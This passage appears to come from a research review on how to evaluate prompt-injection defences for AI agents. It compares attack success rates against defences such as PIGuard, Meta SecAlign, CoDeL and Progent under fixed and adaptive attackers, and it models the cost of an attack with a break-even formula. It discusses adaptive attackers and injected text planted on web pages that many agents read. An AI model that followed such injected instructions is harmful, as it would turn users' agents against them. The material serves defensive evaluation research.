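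Results for the same defences under heavier attack suggest how much AutoDojo misses. Nasr and colleagues' search broke PIGuard in 49% to 71% of scenarios, depending on the model it was protecting. Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 18.9% of the time in Yang and colleagues' AutoDojo test and 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' search. Those two results come from models of different sizes, and the search had far more queries and feedback, so the gap reflects more than AutoDojo's limits. But a defence that scores 8.1% on AutoDojo could still fail much more often against a determined attacker.

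The mix of tasks also affects the score. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A defender with a low average attack success rate could still have a serious weakness on tasks of the second kind, which become more common as people hand more work to agents.

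ASPI seems to test an unusual situation as much as a strong attacker. Ma and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents become much easier to hijack when seeking clarification of an ambiguous request. CoDeL had its worst result on ASPI, and its lead over Meta SecAlign shrank from 57% to 29%, so its training may not have prepared it well for this situation.

SecOPD's results are a reason not to read too much into CoDeL's scores. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 7B, SecOPD allowed 4.6% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, almost the same as CoDeL's 4.2%. But Yin and colleagues' attacker broke a larger model with the SecOPD defence in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts. CoDeL may be more robust, since it was trained against changing attacks and SecOPD lost much more usefulness on the same benchmark. To find out, researchers could run the staged attacker against both CoDeL and the version trained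 on fixed attacks. If the loop works as supporters say, CoDeL should hold out much longer.

Defences that don't rely on training can also keep AutoDojo's success rate low. Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request, whatever the model decides to do. It held AutoDojo's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, and it lowered ordinary task success by at most seven percentage points across the models Ma and colleagues tested. Nasr and colleagues left out a stricter group of defences, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside material. Attacks on these defences could not succeed in most of the scenarios Nasr and colleagues used, but the defences suit only a limited range of tasks. A developer can put limits of this kind around a trained defender, so that an attack that fools the model still can't do much.

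### Robustness as the cost of an attack

If some attacker can break nearly every defender, a success rate on its own is not very informative, because it depends on how hard the attacker tried. An alternative is to measure the queries, computing time or money that a successful attack requires. A loop could then be worthwhile even if it never produced an unbreakable defender, provided that it raised these requirements enough.

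Nasr and colleagues recorded how many queries their search needed before its first success in each scenario. These are the results for three models without any added defence. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, so the first two rows show what that training bought:

| Model | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
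| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training cut the fixed attack's success rate by six-sevenths. It also made the search need about two and a half times as many queries to succeed, but the median of 37 is still very few. That median leaves out scenarios the search never broke, so it understates the number of queries needed against GPT-5 Mini, which resisted in a quarter of scenarios.

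A median also doesn't show how quickly an attacker's success rises with extra effort. Wallace and colleagues plot how the attack success rate changes with the number of queries and, in another experiment, how the number of successful attacks changes with the amount of text the attacker generated. These curves are better than a median because they show whether the attacker's success levels off or keeps climbing.

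The cost of finding an attack is separate from the cost of using it. Yin and colleagues had to train through three stages to break Terra, but applying the finished attacker to GPT-6 Luna took no further training. The same thing happened with KataGo, where a person could learn in advance an attack that had taken a great deal of computing to discover. Suppose an attack costs F to develop and c per attempt, succeeds with probability p, and earns the attacker G when it works. If pG is greater than c, the attacker breaks even after

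$$N=\frac{F}{pG-c}$$

attempts on different targets. With invented figures of $10,000 for development, one cent per attempt and $50 per success, the three success rates below come from Yin and colleagues' tests of Terra and Sol and from the figure that Schneier quoted for Claude Opus 5:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 18.3% | about 1,100 |
| 2.9% | about 6,900 |
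| 0.2% | about 111,000 |

Needing 111,000 attempts may deter an attacker who has to single out each victim, but it may not deter one who plants text on a popular web page that thousands of agents read. An attack that works on several companies' models also spreads F over many more targets. However, a developer who notices the attack and retrains the model within days limits how many attempts the attacker gets. How quickly the developer retrains can therefore matter as much as how robust the current model is.

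Nasr and colleagues are wary of claims based on the cost of an attack. Cryptography is secure because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, and they argue that a defence breakable in a day by a cluster of GPUs offers no comparable protection. That is a fair objection to calling such a defender secure, but a less persuasive reason not to measure cost, because most criminals want a profit and can choose other targets.

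The existing figures are too incomplete to show whether escalation increases the resources an attack needs more than other training does. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (in A100 equivalents) on automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests to GPT-5.6, but that total doesn't show how much compute each successful attack took. Yin and colleagues don't report the resources used in their three stages. A useful comparison would give the same attacker the same budget against two defenders that differ only in whether their training attacks kept adapting, and plot its success rate against each defender as it uses more of that budget.
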